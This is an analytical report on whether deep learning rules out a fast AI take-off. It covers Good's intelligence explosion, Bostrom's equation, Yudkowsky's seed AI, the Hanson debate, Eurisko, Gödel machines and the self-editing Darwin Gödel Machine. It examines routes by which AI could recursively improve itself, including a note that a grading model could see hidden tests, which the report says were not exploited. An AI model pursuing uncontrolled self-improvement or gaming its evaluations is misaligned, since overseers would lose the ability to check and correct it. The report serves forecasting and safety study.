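# Fast AI take-off and incremental progress in deep learning

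## What is a fast AI take-off, and why might deep learning prevent one?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), take-off means the transition from AI roughly as capable as a human to AI that far exceeds any human. Many authors call the starting point artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The end point, superintelligence, is less clearly defined because researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence. They also disagree about how long the transition would take, and the report lists the speed of capability gain as one of three main points that divide forecasters.

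In this report, a fast take-off is a passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in minutes to weeks. The usual scale of speeds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to its fourth chapter, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. This report also counts weeks, which that scale leaves out, as fast. Others use the terms more loosely. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's well-known "slow" take-off is "by no means" slow, according to the textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The textbook also separates speed from continuity, since capabilities could rise smoothly and still rise very fast.

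The mechanism usually proposed for a fast take-off is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", but did not estimate how long it would last. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the technology-ethics institute IEET, interprets him as more concerned with how the explosion starts than with its extent or later speed. His reasoning implies that a machine better than every human at designing machines could build a better successor, but it doesn't establish how much better the successor would be or how long the work would take.

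Recent definitions of an intelligence explosion include a time scale. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, define it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement would drive this acceleration, as AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more in building the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to cover an AI that alters its own files, an AI that builds an entirely new successor, cases where humans still do almost all of the work, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement can therefore happen without an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion can also be too slow to count as a fast take-off, for example if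 it takes eight months.

Bostrom tried to close the gap in Good's argument with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything until both terms have values. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once human-level AI attracted money and interest, and to rise much faster after crossover, the point at which most of the effort comes from the AI itself. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example that shows how far ordinary tools are from crossover. Suppose Google makes searching 10 percent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches. Google then saves 0.05 percent of its working time, and its next improvement comes about 1.0005 times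 as fast as the last. If the same 10 percent applied to everything the staff do, the feedback would be about 200 times stronger.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be very low if researchers lacked only one key insight and then found it. He concluded that a fast or moderate take-off was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. The guide's author rebuilt the case in ten steps but did not think it held. Those steps lead only to a transition within "minutes to years".

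The objection from deep learning is about the bottom line. It starts from how people build AI today.

### Neural networks and symbolic programs

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which programmers don't write the way they write a spreadsheet or a web browser. For example, a small network might read handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. Its programmers first specify an architecture, a plan of what connects to what. This network takes in 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, passes them through a middle layer of 128 units, and outputs a score for each of the ten digits. Every unit multiplies each of its inputs by some number, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights, and this network has 101,770 of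 them. The computer initially fills them in at random, so the network's answers are worthless at the start.

The programmers also write a training procedure. It runs a batch of labelled images through the network and computes a single number, the loss *L*, for how wrong the answers were. Then it works out, for each weight *w*, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

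*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The step size *η* is a small number that the programmers choose. After many thousands of such steps, the network reads digits well. Deep learning means using such networks with many layers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained with the same procedure at a far larger scale. They have billions of weights or more, train on a large part of the internet's text, and first learn to predict the next piece of text.

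Training uses code, data and computing power to produce weights. The code is fairly short, and people can read it because people wrote it. What the network has learned is stored in the weights, which nobody wrote. Someone who read all 101,770 of them would not find a rule such as "a closed loop is probably a zero".

Symbolic AI works from explicit rules and representations. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics, used several hundred rules of the form "if the organism has these features, there is this much evidence that it is that species". When MYCIN gave a wrong answer, its developers could trace the rules that produced it and edit the faulty one. A neural network that mistakes a 7 for a 1 has no such rule to edit. Its developers add training examples, or change the architecture or training procedure, then retrain it and check whether the error rate has dropped,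 and often it hasn't and they have to try something else.

Much of the early writing on fast take-off was about readable systems. Its main example was the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and rewrite its own code.

### The argument in five steps

The argument against a fast take-off turns up more in online discussion than in journals, and usually in pieces. Put together, it goes like this:

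1. A fast take-off needs cycles of improvement that are quick, cheap and large in effect.
2. Such cycles need either a system that understands its own design or a few insights of great effect.
3. Neural networks offer neither. Their workings are opaque, and they improve through local changes that researchers find by trial and error.
4. So each cycle of improvement is slow, costly and small in effect.
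5. So there will be no fast take-off.

Suppose that "far superhuman" in step 1 meant a thousandfold gain on some measure of capability (the figure is arbitrary). That is about ten doublings, so if each cycle doubled capability, it would have to finish in under three days for the whole process to fit into four weeks. If each cycle yielded a gain of only 1 percent, the process would take about 695 cycles, or one every 58 minutes. Smaller gains per cycle therefore require faster cycles. In either case, the cycles must need little enough compute to run on existing chips, because nobody can build a new data centre in four weeks.

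Step 2 draws on a common intuition that sudden progress comes from understanding. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Are there simple changes to chimps*, which asks whether a small change could help animals build up culture as people do, wrote that with more understanding one can find more fundamental insights, which lead to discontinuities. Bostrom's last key insight is an extreme case. Without understanding, this route to sudden jumps seems closed. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, written when AI research was about sixty years old, called it "grossly implausible" that one insight would crack superhuman intelligence, and pointed to the field's slow but steady progress until then. *Superintelligence 6* added that a late key insight seems rarely to transform a large project, and that one could make the same argument about any technology, not just AI.

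Some people conclude from these steps only that a fast take-off is less likely than it would be if AI systems could read and rewrite their own design. They may still think it likely enough to worry about. Others conclude that an intelligence explosion cannot happen at all.

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, defended the strong conclusion in a 2017 essay titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", though his case was more about intelligence in general than about how people build neural networks. Yudkowsky answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Nine years later, some forecasters hold almost the opposite view to Chollet's. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027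 After All".

The five steps do not by themselves establish the strong conclusion that there will be no intelligence explosion. They address only whether cycles could be fast enough for a take-off lasting minutes to weeks. An explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense could take months, so a cycle of two or three weeks might be fast enough for one, though it is far too slow for a fast take-off. Ruling out an intelligence explosion requires the further premise that the gains from each cycle fail to speed up later cycles.

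### Where the argument is exposed

Step 1 follows almost directly from the definition of a fast take-off. Step 3 describes how the field works, and anyone can check it against the field's history. The argument depends mostly on two other claims: that quick and powerful cycles need self-understanding or great insights (step 2), and that opaque systems and trial and error make cycles slow, costly and small (the move from step 3 to step 4). Someone who rejects either claim could accept step 3 in full and still expect a fast take-off.

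The first objection to step 2 comes from Good himself. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to learn from experience by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Its designers would find the right parameters, and even the right design philosophy, by successive approximation, using a mixture of speculation, theory and experiment. This is close to a description of deep learning. Good saw no conflict between this and an intelligence explosion, because his argument required only that the machine be better than people at designing machines, by whatever method designers use, even if it couldn't read its own workings.

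Bostrom's equation also shows this weakness. Self-understanding and great insights both act on recalcitrance. Effort, the numerator, can grow without either, and Bostrom thought that its growth alone could produce a fast or moderate take-off. According to Chan and colleagues, if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Their work could consist entirely of trial and error. Ord lists several ways this work might feed back into AI development: better chip designs, cheaper or more effective training of the next model, further training of a model's own weights, and changes to the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions. None of these requires an AI to read its weights as a programmer reads code.

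A defender of step 2 can reply that millions of researchers who share one stock of chips will queue for experiments, repeat one another's work and use up the easy ideas. If those obstacles are severe, extra effort won't produce fast cycles, and only something special, such as deep understanding or a great insight, will. But step 2 then depends on how severe the obstacles are, and we can't infer that from the opacity of neural networks.

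The move from step 3 to step 4 has a similar problem. Breeding is a fair comparison, since for most of history breeders knew nothing of genes and selected whatever turned out well. This takes decades per generation with oak trees, but bacteria, which can divide every twenty minutes, can evolve drug resistance within days with no breeder or understanding involved. The pace depends on how long a trial takes, how many can run at once, and how much a successful one adds. For neural networks, the corresponding factors are training time, chips and research yields. Each of the three adjectives in step 4 needs its own evidence, particularly because gradual progress need not be slow.

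Some such evidence does favour step 4. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently take three months or more, so a take-off that had to wait for even one new run of that length could not happen within weeks. But they also note that developers can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately, and can improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from the beginning. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argued from general engineering experience that scientific and engineering projects do not run on timescales of days or hours, though it allowed that this might change to some degree. That experience comes entirely from projects with human staff, and it combines the time people spent thinking and writing code with the time they spent waiting for results. An AI researcher could greatly reduce the time spent thinking and coding, but a three-month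 training run on a given set of chips would still take three months unless somebody found a way to train with less computation.

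## Would a symbolic system have improved itself faster?

A change to a program made of readable rules can take effect without a three-month training run. If AI had been built this way, an AI that could program might have gone through thousands of versions of itself in the time it takes to train one large neural network. People who argue from deep learning against a fast take-off usually accept this and reply only that neural networks are different. But nobody built the general, readable AI that the comparison assumes, and the few programs that came near it did not take off.

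### Seed AI

The seed AI that Yudkowsky (2002) described in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* was a large system of specialised, interdependent parts, not a simple program that would build itself up from nothing. He expected programmers to do nearly all of the early work. A young seed AI could improve only small pieces of itself, using simple measures of performance that the programmers supplied.

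Its understanding would then grow in stages. At the lowest stage, it could make code run faster without changing what the code does, as compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions) already do. Later it would understand what a piece of code is for, and could replace it with a different way of doing the same job. At the highest stage Yudkowsky described, it could connect a general idea of intelligence to its own thinking, and its thinking to its source code, and so invent new parts for itself. He added that the new parts would not automatically be better than the old ones.

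In his view, such an AI would overtake its makers partly because people are bad at programming. They can see scenes but have no comparable sense for code, so a human programmer is like a blind painter who fills in a picture one pixel at a time. An AI with a built-in sense for code might beat human programmers well before it matched them in general intelligence.

He also expected a kind of feedback that people have never had. Human knowledge has grown faster and faster because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more, but the brains that acquire it have stayed much the same. A seed AI's gains would improve the system that produces them. "Recursive Self-Improvement", one of his 2008 posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), gives the example of an AI asked for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem,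 except that the AI itself relies on such an algorithm and can install the new one.

He compared the difference with two ways of owning a bond. If *y* is the return, *t* the time and *m* the interest rate, then an owner who spends the interest gets

*y* = *m* · *t*

and one who reinvests it gets

d*y*/d*t* = *m* · *y*, so that *y* = *e*^(*m* · *t*)

At 10 percent a year for thirty years, the first owner collects three times the price of the bond in interest, while the second ends up with about twenty times the price. Yudkowsky warned that equations like these could not describe a real self-improving AI, but he used them to argue that past trends are a poor guide once a process's output feeds back into it. In "Hard Takeoff", posted a day later, he argued that such a loop should either level off or accelerate sharply, because a gentle rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right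 strength. He expected it to accelerate sharply, over weeks or hours.

Yudkowsky wanted a separate name for an AI that rewrites its own thinking, and he objected when people said that humanity had been improving itself in the same sense since it invented farming. Usage has since broadened, as Ord's definition shows.

Neural networks look like poor material for a seed AI, and Yudkowsky's remarks about brains explain why. People can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons, and they can't trace how their brains' wiring affects how well they do at anything. A network that inspected its own weights would face much the same problem. But Yudkowsky's explicit complaint about neural networks was that their builders were using them to avoid having to understand intelligence at all. Among other plans, he mocked the idea of buying a computer with as much processing power as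 the brain and running the best available neural network algorithms on it. He likened people with such plans to alchemists, who memorised what acids do and had no idea that chemistry was there to be discovered.

He also criticized symbolic AI, and in the 2002 paper he called semantic nets, diagrams that link words by labelled relations, "poisonous to AI research". A seed AI would have had readable code, but also senses and concepts of its own, which he thought the symbolic programs of the time lacked. Because of this difference, the failures of those programs don't refute his proposal, and their readability gives it little support.

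He also allowed for a fast take-off that starts without self-understanding. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a third post from 2008, programmers with little or no deep insight find tricks that work and build a mind less intelligent than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very clever human, figures out how intelligence works, and only then goes through the fastest part of the take-off. This mind would need some way to modify itself, but it would not have to understand itself first. So even the inventor of seed AI did not hold the strongest form of step 2 of the argument against a fast take-off.

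### Architecture or content

The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in late 2008. Hanson thought their main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether one project could race far ahead of everyone else. He thought this depended on how much architecture matters in AI. By "architecture" he meant a system's most important and least modular features, and by "content" its many small modular ones. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights about architecture to matter most. Hanson pictured many developers sharing standards, trading content and improving their AIs mainly by adding more of it.

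One of Hanson's test cases was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team set out to do that, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that these usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

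Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A computer might make someone 10 percent better at certain problems, but a mouse cannot design better mice. If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, he wrote, the outcome might have been different. Hanson doubted that the gain was as small as 10 percent, and asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really so little ahead of one with 1950s tools.

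Hanson also argued that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness, multiplying it about a million times, would be nowhere near enough for Yudkowsky's scenario. That seems a very high bar, since almost anyone would call a millionfold gain within a few weeks a fast take-off. His better point was that he could see no sign of such a run of insights. AI research looked to him like endless variations on a few recycled designs, in systems that had far too little content. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got a great many details right. Nobody expects one city to suddenly pull ahead of the others because of a brilliant theory of cities.

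Yudkowsky's evidence came from human evolution. Natural selection works without insight, through small variations on what already exists. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and human intelligence did not need a hundred times the computing power of a chimpanzee's. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. He inferred that the search for better brains had not run into diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. Since humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, he also thought a few last changes to a design might bring a huge jump in ability.

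He called this second inference only a light suggestion, because the two lines have been separate long enough to collect many changes. In another post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he guessed that a whole series of improvements had put humans ahead, each preparing the way for the next. If so, human evolution is weak evidence that a few deep insights made the difference. The inference about diminishing returns also has a gap, because it assumes that selection pressure on brains stayed roughly constant, and he allowed that it may have risen in the last few million years. If it did, each unit of pressure may have produced less and less improvement even though the overall pace did not slow. We are also looking back from the one lineage that reached human intelligence, when many others had just as long and did not reach it.

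Hanson saw the human advantage as a one-time gain that came when people became able to accumulate culture, and he asked what evidence there was that natural selection had ever come across many powerful architectural insights close together. I think the example of human evolution weakens the argument against a fast take-off more than it weakens Hanson's position. Evolution involves no understanding, yet it produced brains that design computers. It was slow partly because generations are long, which also makes oak trees slow to breed.

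A real advantage of understanding a system is being able to change many parts of it together, which small blind steps do not allow. The 2002 paper gives the example of DNA, which has 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so several words are redundant. Reassigning one of them to a new amino acid might be useful, but it would garble every gene that already contains that word unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Evolution can't coordinate those changes, whereas a programmer who understands readable code can rename something everywhere at once. Neural network researchers are less confined than evolution, however, since they too can change the architecture, data and training procedure together and test the combination.

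On content, Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs could hardly trade what they had learned. A programmer in 2008 could get databases of recorded chess games, but not another program's knowledge of chess, so each new system had to do its own learning. This would favour a single project that did everything for itself. He also thought locality mattered less than Hanson supposed, because AIs as a group could still outrun people even if no single AI outran the others.

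Hanson believed in many small improvements, but he still expected, or at least took seriously, an enormous acceleration. He thought past trends gave reason to watch for a transition, lasting several years sometime in the next century, to a world economy that grows a hundred or a thousand times faster. He found Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks unpersuasive, because real economies contain dozens of factors that speed one another up, and these usually add up to steady exponential growth.

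### Eurisko and Cyc

Computer scientists have wanted self-improving software since their field began, as Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. The closest thing to a test of self-improvement in a readable system is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built.

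Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some suggested designs, such as fleets for the space-war game Traveller. Others suggested new heuristics, and these could operate on any heuristic, including themselves. According to *Recursion, Magic*, the program began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It became champion at Traveller without having played a human before, and Lenat also applied it to computer chip design. Then its progress stalled. Its changes to itself did not lead to enough further changes, even though Lenat helped prune the heuristics.

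Yudkowsky's explanation was that Eurisko altered itself either blindly or by simple rules, and had no abstract knowledge of where good heuristics were likely to be. Lenat drew a different lesson, which Hanson found plausible, that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little. On either account, Eurisko lacked knowledge, even though it could read and rewrite all of its own rules. Lenat reported that most of the conceptual effort had gone into finding a notation in which heuristics could change themselves usefully without constantly breaking, which suggests that most possible edits are bad even in a symbolic program.

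I wouldn't put much weight on the details. The 2002 paper called the results controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, and *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) reported no known confirmation of them. Lenat's pruning also makes it hard to tell how much of the success belonged to the program. Eurisko's failure to take off is less doubtful, but it was far less intelligent than a person, so we can't infer from its stall what a readable AI with human-level ability would do.

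Lenat acted on his lesson by starting Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it was supposed to ask questions, read, and learn for itself. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1993 that content was the bottleneck in AI, and that they changed Cyc's code only when the content required it.

By 2008 Cyc had been running for more than twenty years. Hanson called the size, scope and integration of its knowledge base spectacular, but he also thought that it held only a small fraction of common sense and gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI any time soon. Yudkowsky thought that nearly all of it was fake knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random string and seeing what the AI could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc, he argued, would be left with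 a little simple mathematics, because only the English words connected its statements to the world. Hanson objected that the same treatment would ruin anybody's conversation, since other people would no longer recognise the words.

Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed. Today's leading systems took their broad knowledge from ordinary text instead. This fits Lenat's view that an AI has to know a great deal, but not his view that people would first have to write it down in logic. Cyc's makers could read any statement in it and correct it immediately, but they still had to supply each new statement themselves, and each added very little.

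### Proof before every rewrite

Eurisko had no reliable way to tell good changes from bad ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a complete remedy in the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that LessWrong's *Seed AI* treats as a rigorous specification of a self-improving AGI. A Gödel machine starts with a formal description of its own hardware and software, its goal, and what it may assume about its surroundings. One part of it searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved that

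expected utility if it switches now > expected utility if it keeps the old code and goes on searching

Utility here measures how well the machine achieves its goal. The right-hand side includes all the better rewrites the machine might find later, so a switch that passes the test is worth making at once, given the machine's assumptions.

The machine could find such a proof for some rewrites. It might prove that a new sorting routine gives the same output as the old one in fewer steps, and that the time saved is worth the switch. But if a rewrite changes which scientific hypotheses the machine tests first, whether it helps depends on what the world is like, and the machine can prove nothing about that beyond what its designers' assumptions imply. If those assumptions are wrong, the proof doesn't guarantee an improvement. People usually settle such questions by trying the change and looking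 at the results, but good results don't prove that the change is an improvement.

Finding the proofs is hard as well. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10^34 strings of 20 symbols, and a proof about a large program would be far longer than that. A blind search is hopeless, and a clever one needs the kind of insight that the machine was supposed to develop. Some real improvements might also be unprovable, so the machine would have to pass over them for ever. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove.

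Yudkowsky wanted something like this standard for safety. He saw no way to build an AI that reliably kept good goals unless its makers understood it well enough for its changes to itself to be provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic. He expected that understanding to speed up such an AI and the demand for precision to slow it down. An AI that skips the proofs can try far more changes, but it has to find out which ones work, as Eurisko did and neural network researchers do.

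*Recursion, Magic* gives an example of how little a program can gain from access to its own code. Suppose an optimising compiler makes itself 20 percent faster and uses the saved time to look for more optimisations. It can easily edit all of its source code, but each round adds only a fifth as much as the last. The total speedup might reach 24 percent after the second round and 24.8 percent after the third, and it would never exceed 25 percent.

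Edits that are quick to test speed up self-improvement only if enough of them help. In an invented example, a symbolic program that tests 10,000 edits to itself every day, of which one in a million helps, finds an improvement every hundred days on average. A neural network team that tests 20 changes a week, of which one in 20 helps, finds one every week.

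## Can a neural network redesign itself?

Eurisko could change its own rules, but a language model that writes excellent code has no such rules to edit, because what it has learned is spread over billions of weights. In 2023, several writers on online AI safety forums argued that the kind of self-improvement Yudkowsky described therefore has little relevance to deep learning, and that people should consider a fast take-off less likely than they used to.

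### The argument from opacity

Programmers build ordinary software out of parts they can understand and replace one at a time. Training a neural network only searches for weights that lower the loss, and a tidy design scores no better than a messy one that makes the same predictions. A trained network therefore need not have separate parts for separate jobs, and a single weight may affect many jobs.

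Yudkowsky's example of an AI that installs a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories is hard to apply to a neural network, because the same weights hold both what the network remembers and how it remembers it. In a symbolic program, the algorithm is separate from the memories, so a seed AI could improve its fairly simple code without considering its enormous store of data. Checking a change to a network is just as hard as making one, since confirming that an edit to the weights leaves the AI's goals alone might require an analysis about as complicated as the weights themselves.

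If nobody can improve a network part by part, the only way left to get a better one is to train it. A model might think of a better architecture in an afternoon, but someone would still have to train a new network from scratch, which would take many chips and a long time, and probably could not be done in secret. The forum writers concluded that an AI could not go through many generations in a day. They mostly still expected some feedback, since AI could help to build its successors, but each generation would take time and money that a seed AI would not have needed. One of them complained that many people had stopped expecting a seed AI but were still as confident in a fast take-off, even though seed AI had been the main reason to expect one.

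That complaint is fair against people who rested their whole case on seed AI. But *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* describes seed AI as Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning, not a certainty. Someone whose top guess turns out wrong should become less confident, and how much less depends on the other ways an AI could improve AI.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh made an older version of the argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He distinguished the intelligence to do a task from the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. Deep learning had by then made machines much better at recognising speech and objects, but this had not improved deep learning itself. "The deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves", he wrote, and every improvement to them had come from people. Walsh was arguing against runaway exponential growth, and he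 still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

Walsh was right about the systems of 2016, which could label photographs but couldn't write code. His distinction is less clear for a system whose task is programming, because programming is a large part of improving AI. Such a system could edit its weights directly, train further on data it generates, rewrite its scaffold (the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions), or rewrite the code and data used to train its successor.

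### Editing the weights

Researchers can already make small, deliberate edits to a language model's weights. Suppose we want a model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. We can treat the weights of one layer, arranged in a table *W*, as a device for looking things up. A list of numbers *k* that stands for the tower goes in, and another list, *Wk*, comes out and carries what the model associates with the tower. We work out the output *v* that would make the model answer "Rome", and then make the smallest change to *W* that produces it. In the simplest version this is

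*W* ← *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

where *k*ᵀ is the same list written as a row. The layer now turns *k* into exactly *v*. It also gives a different output for every other input that overlaps with *k*. If the list for the Louvre overlaps with the tower's by a tenth, its output shifts by a tenth as much, which may be enough to move some of the Louvre's associations towards Rome. Practical methods choose the change more carefully, to disturb common inputs less, but some disturbance remains. Over many edits it can add up until the model gets worse at unrelated tasks.

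Editing a model so that it places a tower in another city takes very little computation, and checking the edit takes only some questions about the tower and some about other things. Such edits would be an ideal way to improve an AI within hours if we knew what to change. Making a model better at mathematics is far harder than moving the tower, because for the tower we know which output we want and roughly where to intervene, while for a skill we usually know neither. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that their method for tracing the steps inside a language model gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and designing a better step is harder than tracing an existing one.

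An AI might become much better than people at editing a network's weights directly. One suggestion from the 2023 discussions was that AI could learn to predict the effects of such edits, much as it learned to predict how proteins fold, and could then build new reasoning circuits into a network. But ordinary training already computes, for every weight at once, which direction would reduce the loss on a given batch of examples. An AI editing weights would have to find better changes with less computation, and it would probably have to run the network on many examples to check that they were better. So weight editing could remain a poor way to improve an AI even if networks became much easier to understand.

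### Training on its own output

A model can also change its weights through ordinary training on data it has generated. It attempts many problems, an automatic test picks out the good attempts, and further training makes attempts like those more likely. Nobody has to understand the weights, but there has to be a test that is easier to run than the problem is to solve. Formal proofs and computer programs suit this method well, since a computer can check a proof or run a program far more easily than it can write either.

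The best-known success is the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It started from random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Its weights were as opaque as any other network's, and it improved through an enormous number of small steps. So opacity and trial and error don't by themselves make progress slow, at least when a program can determine the winner from the rules of a game with almost no computation.

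General intelligence has no such rule book. AlphaGo Zero also didn't change the learning algorithm that DeepMind's researchers had written, so it became far better at Go without becoming any better at designing Go programs, which fits Walsh's distinction.

A similar worry applies to language models. In the blog post *Recursive Improvement*, the software engineer Tim Kellogg (2025) pointed out that one method of recursive training assumes the model can already do a little of what it is practising. He thought that repeated training could then push that ability to its full potential and max out benchmarks so fast that it would look like "insane progress", without leading to a singularity. This was a hunch, and he expected another kind of training, reinforcement learning, to produce the new abilities in the first place.

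A more general argument is that human text is the wrong material. A model that learns to predict what people write learns to imitate people, and nobody far more intelligent than a human has written anything for it to learn from. It would have to write its own textbooks, so to speak. Suppose that a model *k* times as capable needs *k* times as many weights, and that a model with *k* times as many weights needs *k* times as much text. Each word also costs about *k* times as much to produce, because the model that writes it is larger. The cost of the text then grows as

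*k* · *k* = *k*²

The text would require four times as much computation for a model twice as capable. If computing power only doubled between generations, progress would slow, because each generation would take twice as long as the last.

Almost every step of this calculation is open to doubt, because nobody has a scale that defines "twice as capable". The writer who proposed it admitted choosing the growth of computing power arbitrarily, to get an interesting result. The calculation also assumes that a model can learn only by imitation. But a model that trains on proofs accepted by a checker can learn to prove things that no human has proved, because the checker can verify a proof regardless of its author's ability. The argument is stronger for skills that we can't check, such as judging which research question is worth a year of work.

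### Rewriting the scaffold

The scaffold is ordinary readable code, so an AI that can program can edit it like any other program. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that edits its own scaffold. It uses Schmidhuber's idea of an AI that rewrites its own code but replaces his proofs with tests, because even a change that sounds useful, such as a new testing tool, may work well in one setup and confuse a coding agent in another.

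Their starting point was a deliberately simple agent. It consisted of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed, and two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. Each step of the process then went like this:

1. The system picks a "parent" from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
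3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and another 140 if it is among the best.
5. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has nine offspring, the two are about equally likely, so the system keeps returning to agents that look mediocre. This paid off in practice. The ancestry of the best agent included two steps, at iterations 4 and 56, at which the score fell below the parent's.

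After 80 iterations, the system solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The system had given itself tools for viewing a few lines of a file and replacing specific text. It had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

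The comparison most relevant to recursive self-improvement is between the full system and a restricted version in which the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never modified other agents. The restricted version did well at first and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is some evidence of feedback, since agents that were better at programming also seem to have been better at upgrading agents. But a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and a run of the restricted version about $10,000, so the two did not have equal resources.

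The results warrant caution for two other reasons. When o1 diagnosed a failure, it could see the hidden tests that decided whether the agent had passed. Zhang and colleagues looked through the changes and found no sign that the system had written in the answers, and the improvements carried over to other settings. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. Choosing the best of many agents on a few tasks also overstates the winner's ability. The best Polyglot agent solved 38 percent of the 50 tasks used during the search, but only 30.7 percent of the full set.

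A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in the original scaffold, no better than the older model had, and 59.5 percent in the evolved one. A strong model in a poor scaffold can therefore have a lot of unused ability, and better software around it can release that ability suddenly, without any further training. The argument from opacity doesn't account for this kind of jump in progress.

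This jump may also not be repeatable. The original scaffold was deliberately weak, and the evolved agent only matched the best human-built open-source agent whose results had been independently checked. It remained behind the best closed agents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits the whole system, and they left rewriting its training code to future work. A run took about two weeks and built two new agents at a time, with each round taking about eight hours. Rounds that short would allow a take-off within weeks if each brought a large gain and the gains did not run out.

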